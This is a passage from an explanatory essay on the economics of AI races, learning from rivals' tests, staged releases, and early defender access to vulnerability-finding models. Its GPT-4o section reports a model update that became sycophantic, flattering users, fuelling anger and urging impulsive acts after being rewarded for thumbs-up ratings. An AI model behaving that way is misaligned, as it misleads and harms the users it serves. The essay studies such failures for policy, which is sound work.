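In the two-firm model, an unsafe release harms only the firm that made it. But a bad enough disaster would also harm firms that had released nothing.

This can make firms race to release instead of waiting. Suppose that in the first case both firms share the loss of 2 equally, whichever of them released. A lone early mover then expects to gain 0.456 instead of 0.016, and the firm that waits expects to lose 0.216 instead of gaining 0.224. Both now release early. At q = 0.44 this happens to give the highest joint profit, but at q = 0.48 it leaves both worse off, with each earning 0.04 instead of 0.05.

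*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies an extreme version in which a disaster ends all profits for both firms. It begins with a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

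In this model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Disaster arrives at a rate that depends on the leader's technology, and the risk ends once both have stopped. The firms know this rate from the start, so they don't need to experiment to discover it, and they learn only whether the rival has stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would want to stop if its rival did. Each therefore knows that if it stops at that point, the other will follow, so both stop there. They still stop later than would be best for the two together, because until then each is trying to get ahead at the other's expense.

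Delays in seeing the rival's decision can remove this safeguard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% per period and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and disaster strikes after one period on average if the race continues. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if a firm needs more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. That delay is more than 15 times the average time until disaster, so poor monitoring alone would seldom force these firms to race.

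Mistrust makes the problem much worse. It can also make a modest improvement in monitoring harmful, even when a large one would help. Suppose that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive, two rational firms can still both stop at once, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If the news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Each firm would rather continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting for confirmation when news travels faster. Only when the delay is below 0.56 periods is it worth stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow.

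### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A shared disaster is possible only when the most advanced technology is further ahead than safety research can handle. Waiting makes the technology safer because safety research catches up, but the firms learn nothing new about the danger, since they again know the risk in advance.

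Suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Let u be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit, and v the rate at which its rival's progress at top speed lowers it. Let x be the speed of safety research as a share of top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − x)(u − v), firms that start level with safety research will not keep pace with it, because each can do better by racing. If the rate is above (1 − x)u, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. Between these values, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, and the firms may race even though both firms would prefer the slower pace.

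With u = 2, v = 1 and x = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep to its pace give up less growth. Greater danger also makes restraint easier. Similarly, in the two-firm model with private losses, a high enough q stops any firm from releasing early. In both models, firms find it hardest to handle a danger well when it is real but moderate compared with the profits.

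Restraint also depends on how soon firms can see each other's models. If rivals can observe a model only after its deployment, a firm can secretly break an agreement and build a lead internally. With u = 2, v = 1, x = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate of 0.7, restraint is an equilibrium only if models remain hidden for less than about 0.2 periods. In that time, a racing firm's own progress would raise its profit by almost half. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the limit is about 0.6 periods, long enough for profit to more than triple. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

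Transparency has no downside in this model, unlike in the model with mistrust. This is partly because firms are certain their rivals are rational, and partly because they can resume racing if a rival breaks the agreement, whereas a firm that had stopped for good could not respond. A real lab can resume, but it may not trust its rivals, so regulators cannot assume that a small increase in transparency will help.

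### Races between states

Rival governments may care about a competitor's victory as well as their own profits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn how to reduce a technology's risks before using it. In this model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

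*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that the gap between the two sides affects whether they race. When they are nearly level, each may race for fear that the other will win, even if both expect a mutual race to end in ruin. A state that is well ahead may choose to pause, but only if the expected harm from a catastrophe outweighs what it could gain from the race.

*The Suicide Region* (2025) calculates how much liability firms would have to face for waiting to be worthwhile again in a race that risks shared ruin. Firms ruined by a disaster could not pay damages, so it might work better to charge them before release or require them to insure with a company that would survive the disaster.

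### Choosing between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses the choice that Choi and colleagues leave out. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm in reaching AGI.

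*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of the work, models a race in which each firm finishes at a random time and the risk of catastrophe depends on how the winner divided its resources. If catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes the prize. The firms make their choice once, so they can't learn about the danger along the way or respond to what a rival does.

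When more firms compete in this race with the same total resources, they collectively devote more of those resources to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A firm with many rivals has less influence over who wins, so it has less reason to hurry. But its carelessness matters only if it wins, so it also has less reason to be careful.

When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Suppose, as an invented example, that each firm loses 10 in a catastrophe and the prize is worth 4. If a firm stays out while its rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so the firm expects to lose 3. If it joins, the chance rises to 35%, but the firm has an even chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. It then expects to lose 3.5 and gain 1.3. The net loss of 2.2 is smaller than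 the loss from staying out, so the firm joins. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate".

A firm that could convincingly commit to spending more on safety would lead its rivals to slow down too, and all might gain. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this can explain why companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each company to neglect safety. Such requests are weak evidence of unselfish motives, but they may still be sincere.

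The best policy depends on how many firms there are. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. With many firms, it raises that risk. Limiting computing power could therefore delay AGI in a race between two or three labs but make its arrival more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public developer entering the race, can sometimes improve welfare. Mergers would also leave fewer independent labs to learn from, a drawback that doesn't appear in a model where firms don't learn from each other.

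## Evidence that firms wait for rivals

Whether AI developers are more likely to wait or to race depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the first-mover advantage and the risk correlation. Waiting is easier to study in other settings. Economists have run laboratory experiments on bandit problems and studied oil and drug companies, which can learn from rivals' wells and trials.

### Bandit problems in the laboratory

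In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people in Sydney play the success-based model of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. Each player could switch at any moment between a safe option, which gave 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option had an even chance of being good, in which case it gave 2,500 points at random moments, on average once per 100 seconds of use. Otherwise it gave nothing. Games lasted two minutes on average, and players could see each other's choices and payoffs.

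In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member. In the other half, each member's option was good or bad independently, so players learned nothing by watching the others.

With these payoffs, a lone player should stop when p, the probability that the risky option is good, falls to 0.233. A cooperating pair should continue until p falls to 0.103, and a group of three until it falls to 0.054. In Keller and colleagues' equilibria, at least one player free-rides when p is between 0.233 and about 0.35.

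| | Two players, shared quality | Two players, separate quality | Three players, shared quality | Three players, separate quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option while p is so high that everyone should use it | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Use of the risky option in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player using it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Cases where a player started with it and never returned after stopping | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
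| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Players who could learn from each other used the risky option much less in the range where the theory predicts free-riding. But they also used it less at higher values of p, where it was the best choice whatever the others did. Pairs cut their use by 27 percentage points in the free-riding range and by 22 points at the higher values, and the difference is statistically significant. Groups of three cut theirs by 27 and 30 points respectively, so there is no evidence that they free-rode more in the range where the theory predicts it.

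The players also failed to reach the best equilibrium, in which threats keep everyone using the risky option until p falls to 0.233, when they all stop. The rule is simple, and most players with separate options used the risky option first and then stopped for good. Players with a shared option instead took turns, as in the uneven equilibria of Keller and colleagues.

In the few games where p fell below 0.233, players with a shared option still used it between a third and half of the time, although the theory predicts they would stop. Players with separate options used theirs even more, so the encouragement effect does not explain this. Hoelzemann and Klein did not test a model in which that effect should occur, and they leave experiments with hidden choices to later research.

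Free-riding reduced players' gains less than this behaviour might suggest. In theory, a cooperating pair would gain 94 points per player from sharing results, and a pair that took turns would still gain at least 67. For groups of three, the gains are 154 and 93. In the experiment, players with a shared option earned 20% more in pairs and 45% more in groups of three than those with separate options, though the difference for pairs is only weakly significant.

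Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, used a shorter game in which it was clear who should go first. Fifty-two players played 20 rounds in pairs, with two periods in each round. In each period, a player chose between a fixed sum and three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, earning $5 for each red ball drawn. Both players saw the results of any first-period draws before the second period. The fixed sum was $4, $8 or $12, and a player offered $8 always had a partner offered $4 or $12.

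The three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so a player offered $4 should draw and one offered $12 should not. For a player offered $8, drawing costs 50 cents in the first period. If the partner doesn't draw, the information makes the second period worth $1.25 more, so the player does better by drawing. If the partner does draw, the information from three more draws is worth only about 14 cents, so the player does better by free-riding.

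Players offered $4 drew 95% of the time, and those offered $12 drew only 2% of the time. Players offered $8 should never have drawn when their partner was offered $4, because they could free-ride on the information from their partner's draw, but they drew 22% of the time. When their partner was offered $12, they should always have drawn, because their partner would not provide the information, but they drew only 47% of the time.

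Players made the second mistake more often even though it cost them more, about 75 cents compared with 36. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalued information, but a dislike of risk could have the same effect. Either way, a developer like these players would run too few trials even without a rival to learn from, and an observer could mistake this for free-riding.

### Drilling before the lease runs out

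Oil companies face the same choice with far more at stake. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979 in parts of the Gulf of Mexico where nobody had drilled before. Each buyer had five years to start exploring or lose the lease, and a neighbour's well could show whether the buyer's own tract was worth drilling.

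Hendricks and Porter model this as a war of attrition, in which each of two neighbours would rather the other drilled first. They put the average value of drilling a lease at $3.65 million in 1972 dollars. A well cost about $1.5 million and half of the explored tracts were unproductive, so seeing a neighbour's result first could save a company about $0.75 million on average. Waiting a quarter of a year cost about 1% of the lease's value, or $36,500. A company is therefore indifferent between drilling and waiting if it thinks there is a 5% chance that its neighbour will drill that quarter. If both drill with that probability each quarter, there is a 15% chance that neither will have drilled when the last quarter begins.

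The leases broadly fit this model. The share of unexplored leases that companies drilled each quarter fell for about three years, then rose slowly and jumped at the end of the lease. Companies never explored 24.3% of the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of these.

Companies that rushed to drill before a deadline may have been waiting for each other, or they might simply have postponed the expense. But Hendricks and Porter found the same pattern in small and large areas, whereas companies that coordinated would have finished sooner where there were fewer tracts. In the smallest areas, with only a few tracts each, drilling often did end early, so some neighbours may have coordinated. The direct evidence of learning is weaker. Companies were more likely to drill where others had already drilled, but the number of successful wells mattered less than one would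 expect.

Neighbours may also compete for the same oil. Lin Lawell (2013) estimated a model that allows for both this competition and the free information from a neighbour's exploration, and found that companies responded strategically to their neighbours on small tracts but not on large ones. On small tracts, a neighbour's exploration reduced a company's profits by about $26 million. If free information were the only link between them, the neighbour's exploration should have raised profits.

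### Confidential wells in the North Sea

In British waters, companies share the profits of an oil field that crosses their blocks, so they have less reason to rush to drill before a neighbour pumps out the oil. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses drilling records from these waters between 1964 and 1990 to estimate the cost of free-riding.

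A company that drilled an exploration well usually had the right to keep the result confidential for five years. The government then published it, often late, so the average delay was closer to six years. But results also got out earlier, because companies swapped or sold data, shared contractors and partners, and could see a rival change its behavior after finding oil.

Hodgson first measured how informative wells are about their surroundings. The chances of success at two sites one block (18 kilometres) apart have a correlation of 0.47. Three blocks away, a well's result is no longer informative. In line with this pattern, companies drilled more after nearby successes and less after nearby failures. They also explored more where they held more of the surrounding blocks and so would use more of the information themselves.

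Hodgson estimated that companies behaved as if they had seen 64% of the results from their rivals' confidential wells. The estimate comes from comparing how companies reacted to their own results and to their rivals'. For example, it would be 64% if a company were 10 percentage points more likely to drill again after its own success than after its own failure, and the difference were 6.4 points when the well belonged to a rival. This assumes that companies treat a result they know about in the same way whoever drilled the well.

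Hodgson then simulated the industry without free-riding by having each company assume that its rivals would never drill again and that no hidden result would ever become public. Companies still learned from rivals' wells when the results arrived, but they had no reason to wait for them.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Wells per developed block | Discounted surplus, $ billion |
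|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 47 | 5.35 |
| No free-riding | 1,675 | 56 | 31 | 9.27 |
| Immediate sharing, companies' decision rules unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 42 | 6.96 |
| Immediate sharing, companies adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 45 | 4.72 |
| Companies maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 25 | 13.02 |

By this estimate, companies would have explored about a year and a half earlier without free-riding, and the combined surplus of companies and government would have been 52% higher before discounting. Sharing all results immediately, with companies' decision rules unchanged, would have raised that surplus by just under a quarter because companies would have drilled fewer wells in barren areas. By the same estimate, separate companies drilled almost 30% fewer wells than a cooperating industry would have.

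A regulator could change the confidentiality period, though it couldn't make companies believe that their rivals will never drill again. Hodgson simulated periods of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years and let companies adjust to each. Cutting the period from the actual five years to zero would reduce drilling by about 2.5%, because waiting becomes more attractive. It would also raise the number of developed blocks per well by 11.6%, because companies choose better places to drill. Overall, discounted surplus would rise by 28%, to the highest level of the five simulations. Extending the period to 7.5 years would also raise surplus by discouraging waiting, but at ten years the loss of information outweighs this benefit. The period has a limited effect on waiting because companies learn most results early anyway.

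I would not rely much on the 28%. The table above includes a simulation in which companies see every result immediately and adjust to this. That should be nearly the same as a confidentiality period of zero, yet the discounted surplus falls by 12%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also reports identical figures for two unrelated simulations, one without fluctuating oil prices and one that groups each company's blocks together, so at least one column is probably a mistake. The evidence that companies respond less to rivals' wells than to their own does not depend on these simulations, but whether a shorter confidentiality period helps on balance is less certain than the paper suggests.

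The companies could have paid each other for results, and the simulations imply large gains from doing so. Hodgson suggests that they did not because well data gave them an advantage in later licence applications, and because buyer and seller could not easily agree on what a result was worth. Hendricks and Porter add that companies interpreted the same geological surveys differently and did not want to reveal their interpretations. AI labs that tried to sell each other safety findings could face similar problems, since a finding may reveal how a lab built its model.

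### Failed drug trials

Drug trials are closer to the accident-based models because a failed trial is bad news about every similar drug. The failure also removes a competitor, which gives the remaining companies a reason to continue. Krieger (2021, *Trials and Terminations*) weighs these two effects by comparing how often companies abandon projects before and after a rival's failure, with projects that the news does not affect as a control group.

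When a rival's drug fails, what companies learn from the failure matters more than the loss of a competitor. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project when the failed drug was for the same disease and based on the same technology, and they respond most when the products are most alike. But this does not show that they had been waiting for the rival's results, because a company could run its trials as fast as possible and still stop when a rival reports bad news. Evidence of waiting would have to come from companies that started later, or spent less, because they expected a rival's results.

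Companies may have the least financial reason to run the most informative trials. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs. They also argue that incremental candidates are easier to evaluate. Similarly, when an AI lab tests an unfamiliar kind of safeguard, the results may be hard to interpret and more useful to others than to the lab itself.

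### From wells and trials to AI models

None of these studies covers AI developers, so they don't show whether any developer has delayed a release to learn about risks from a rival. Release dates alone would not settle this, because a lab that releases after its rival may have been waiting for evidence, finished training later, or lacked computing power. When AI21 Labs chose in 2019 to release a model no larger than those already public, it may have relied on what earlier releases had shown about the risks, or it may have wanted to avoid criticism.

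Better evidence would come from comparing developers. If labs with similar models postponed releases or added tests after a rival's incident, and labs with different models did not, that would show that labs learn from rivals, as in Krieger's study. Showing that they wait for rivals would require further evidence, such as internal plans that made a release date depend on a rival's results, or slower testing at labs that expected a rival to release soon.

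AI labs may also wait less than oil companies do. A dry well stays dry, so its result is still useful when the government publishes it six years later. An AI developer may change its model within months, and a test of the old version may then reveal little about the new one. Oil companies can also use distance to estimate roughly how much they can learn from a neighbour's well, but AI labs have no obvious equivalent. Two labs may not know how similar their models' weaknesses are until both have tested for them.

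Delay is also likely to cost an AI developer much more than it costs an oil company. With Hendricks and Porter's figures, a quarter's delay costs an oil company 1% of the lease's value. If it cost more than 17%, the company would stop waiting, even for a neighbour that was certain to drill.

The dollar example from the beginning shows how the same trade-off might look for an AI developer. After 100,000 quiet uses, q was 0.084 and general release was worth just under $5 million, after an expected liability of $4.2 million. Suppose a rival's release will settle whether the model is dangerous. Knowing the answer would raise the expected value to about $9.2 million, so the developer should wait if the delay reduces that value by less than 46%. If each month of delay reduces the remaining value by 10%, it should wait for up to almost six months. But if it would also lose half of its customers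 by waiting, it should release immediately.

The result depends heavily on liability. If L were $10 million instead of $50 million, the developer would have much less to gain from knowing whether its model was dangerous, so it would wait less than a month to find out. In oil, by contrast, the company that drills a dry well pays for it, so it has a strong reason to care what its neighbour finds.

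## How graduated access changes what is learned and who learns it

A developer that does not wait for a rival's results has to collect its own, and its users bear part of the risk while it does so. Opening access in stages lets it discover frequent harms while the model still has few users. Small stages are much less likely to reveal rare or slow harms. If the developer keeps its results private, rivals may cause the same harms.

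### How stages limit harm

Suppose a dangerous model causes one harm per 10,000 uses on average, so a is 1/10,000. The developer reviews the evidence at the end of each stage and withdraws the model if any harm occurred. With a single stage of a million uses, the developer should expect 100 harms before the first review.

Now suppose it runs stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million uses. The expected harm from each stage is the usual number for that many uses, multiplied by the probability that all earlier stages were quiet:

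0.1 + 1 × e^(−0.1) + 10 × e^(−1.1) + 100 × e^(−11.1) ≈ 4.3.

The million-use stage adds almost nothing to this total, because a model this dangerous has about a 1 in 66,000 chance of reaching it. The 100,000-use stage adds 3.3, because a third of the time the model gets through the first 11,000 uses without a harm. Inserting a 30,000-use stage before the 100,000-use stage would halve the total to 2.2.

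Staged deployment is useful because developers find out about harms late. If a developer learned of each harm as it happened and could switch the model off immediately, it would do so after the first harm, even without stages.

The benefit also depends on how often the model does harm.

| A dangerous model causes one harm per | Expected harms, one stage | Expected harms, four stages | Chance of reaching the last stage |
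|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 1,000 | 4.7 | practically none |
| 10,000 uses | 100 | 4.3 | 0.002% |
| 100,000 uses | 10 | 4.3 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 1 | 1.0 | 89% |

If the model causes harm once per million uses, the early stages will probably reveal none, and the developer will open general access anyway. The stages then delay the release but prevent little harm.

Delay harms society even when the stages work well. If q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 0.2, the four stages prevent about 19 harms on average in the 10,000-use case, but four times out of five they only delay a safe model. The stages are worthwhile if society loses less from the delay than it would from those 19 harms.

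### What small stages miss

In these examples the developer knows how often a dangerous model does harm. A real developer knows only how many harms it has seen. After n uses without a harm, the highest rate it cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which a quiet trial would have had a 5% chance:

e^(−an) = 0.05, so a ≈ 3/n.

Zero harms in 10,000 uses is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. To rule out a rate above one per million, the developer would need three million uses without harm, well over the total for all four stages.

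The figure of 4.3 also depends on the assumptions that early users resemble the public and that every harm is detected before the stage ends. It rises quickly if these assumptions fail.

| One harm per 10,000 public uses, and | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| the four stages work as described | 4.3 |
| the developer hears of only half of the harms | 7.2 |
| early users meet the harm a tenth as often as the public | 34 |
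| each stage's harms come to light only at the end of the next stage | 43 |
| there is only one stage | 100 |

Vetted early users also provide little evidence about misuse. If only criminals cause the harm and the developer admits no criminals before general access, no harms will occur in the first three stages and all 100 will occur in the last.

Before testers can imitate criminals, someone has to think of what criminals might try. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

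Even a large trial can miss slow harms. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it after six months, a two-week trial with a million users will not reveal this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

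OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update went through three checks before general release. It did well in automated evaluations, but none of these measured sycophancy. Expert testers then tried the model by hand, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

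A bigger A/B test would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and the model had learned to please the people who give them. In the single-firm model, β is the probability that a test detects the danger, and for this fault it was close to zero however many users took part. The testers' impressions were harder to measure, but they came from a source that the training had not influenced.

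The general release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the sycophancy problem in its GPT‑4o update, but only one day to release the update to everybody. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. If the company had limited the update to 5% of them over the weekend, it might have found the same problem while exposing a twentieth as many people. This assumes that 5% of users would have complained enough for OpenAI to notice, which the small A/B group had not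 done.

OpenAI could recover quickly because the model ran on its servers. It also helped that flattery is easy to see in a single conversation. The effects of months of flattery would be much harder to detect. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

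OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would comment on a model before its release. Written comments may reveal faults that don't show up in ratings. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and people who turn to a chatbot for emotional support may be unlikely to volunteer or to object to flattery.

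### What rivals learn from a private stage

Any developer could read OpenAI's account and check its own use of thumbs-up ratings. If OpenAI had found the fault in a private trial, it would have had less reason to publish anything, and another developer might have had to make the same mistake to discover it.

In the earlier example of four labs looking for the same hazard, each chose an effort of 0.14 because it could use its rivals' findings. If findings are private, each lab must rely on its own and raises its effort to 0.2.

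Testing therefore increases by about 40%, but each result does much less good. Each lab's chance of being able to fix the hazard is 46% when findings are public but only 20% when they are private, because it must then find the hazard itself. After the cost of testing, the four labs together gain 0.27 with public findings and 0.08 with private ones.

Keeping a lab's findings private is better only if the lab would otherwise not test at all, for example because rivals would use the findings to take too many of its customers.

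Keeping results private can also multiply the harm. Suppose four labs have models with the same fault, which causes one harm per 10,000 uses. If each lab runs the four stages without telling the others, the expected total is about 17 harms. If one lab goes first and publishes its results, the others can avoid repeating the harm, which keeps the expected total at 4.3. Sharing results also makes harmless trials more informative. If four labs each see no harm in 10,000 uses, no lab can rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000 from its own trial, but pooling the 40,000 uses would lower that limit to 0.75 in 10,000.

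When a developer opens the next stage of access, rivals can take this as a sign of safety, as they can when a product stays on sale. But they don't know how many uses the previous stage included, what the developer looked for, or which faults it fixed before continuing. A rival may conclude that models of this kind are safe when the developer's model is safe because of a change the rival hasn't made.

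### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release has a further purpose when a model can find flaws in software. The companies that maintain the software can use the model to repair it, and criminals can use the same model to attack it. Early access gives those companies more time to repair flaws, whether or not the developer learns anything about the model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this head start should be. In its game, the developer chooses a window during which only the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use the previous one. The two then race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the patch is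 out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw.

At each step, a player has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model it uses. A step with a weekly chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, the estimated chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch takes one week. The attacker therefore needs an average of 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender needs 10.2 weeks to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch. The table compares these times with those for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a single flaw and without the route through the patch.

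| Who has which model | Average weeks to a working exploit | Average weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the better model to both the attacker and the defender makes the defender faster but leaves it further behind, whereas giving it only to the defender means the patch comes first on average.

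The full model gives a similar result. As both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses hardly change. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two contested flaws, the developer's best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the defender's losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. Withholding the model from both sides is worse, because the delay hurts the developer without giving the defender a lead.

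The 24-week figure is much less certain than the case for having a window. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The developer's best window also gets shorter as the cost of delay rises, and Landolt and colleagues assume that cost because no public data exist. The weekly chances are estimates that the language model GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five imaginary security experts. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random, some window was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

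The game has only one developer. In practice, an attacker isn't limited to that developer's previous model and can use the best one available from anyone. If a rival releases an equally capable model to the public in week 8, a 24-week window closes in week 8.

### Why partial liability can be best

Defenders also need a reason to use their head start. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. In the model, liability falls on the bank instead of the AI developer, and it determines how hard the bank works during its head start.

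Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm from a breach can be better than holding it liable for all of it, because the attacker reacts. An attacker that expects the bank to repair flaws quickly hurries to exploit them first.

In an invented example, a breach causes $100 million in harm, and the bank can spend either $3 million or $8 million on repairs. The table shows the probability of a breach.

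| | Attacker takes its time | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Bank spends $3 million | 14% | 18% |
| Bank spends $8 million | 8% | 11% |

Suppose the attacker hurries only if it expects the larger repair effort. A bank that has to pay for half the harm spends $3 million on repairs. The expected harm is $14 million, so the total cost to society is $17 million. A bank that has to pay for all the harm spends $8 million, because that is cheaper for the bank whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and hurries, the expected harm is $11 million, and the total is $19 million. Full liability reduces the expected harm by $3 million but adds $5 million of spending.

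If the attacker has no access to the model during the window, it can't hurry. The fully liable bank then spends $8 million and reduces the probability of a breach to 8%, for a total expected cost of $16 million. A longer window therefore calls for liability that is at least as high, and when the bank's initial exposure is low, a long enough window makes full liability best. But a long window keeps the model from everyone else who could benefit from it. Depending on how large this lost benefit is, the best policy may be to withhold the model, give defenders early access, or release it to everyone immediately. The more valuable general access is, the stronger the case for a short window combined with partial liability.

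Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, early access is worthwhile in more cases, but the early-access window need not be longer. The estimates by Landolt and colleagues fit this. Their median window for a single flaw is 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini and 12 weeks for the much more capable Mythos Preview.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic tried early access for defenders on a large scale with Project Glasswing. It announced the programme on 7 April 2026, after many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" to people who may not use them safely.

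Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, in effect a subsidy for searching, and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so some of Anthropic's rivals could study Mythos Preview directly while the public could not.

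Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses data on about 177,000 software flaws publicly disclosed from January 2024 to October 2026. It compares the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After they gained access, the partners and IBM more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and they took no longer to fix them. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws.

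Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. The share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when firms disclose 1,000 and 0.56% when they disclose 2,500. The result is good evidence that publishing so many flaws did not help attackers, which was a real worry, but it does not show that attackers did less damage than before. Some of the repaired flaws might have led to attacks later, but Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

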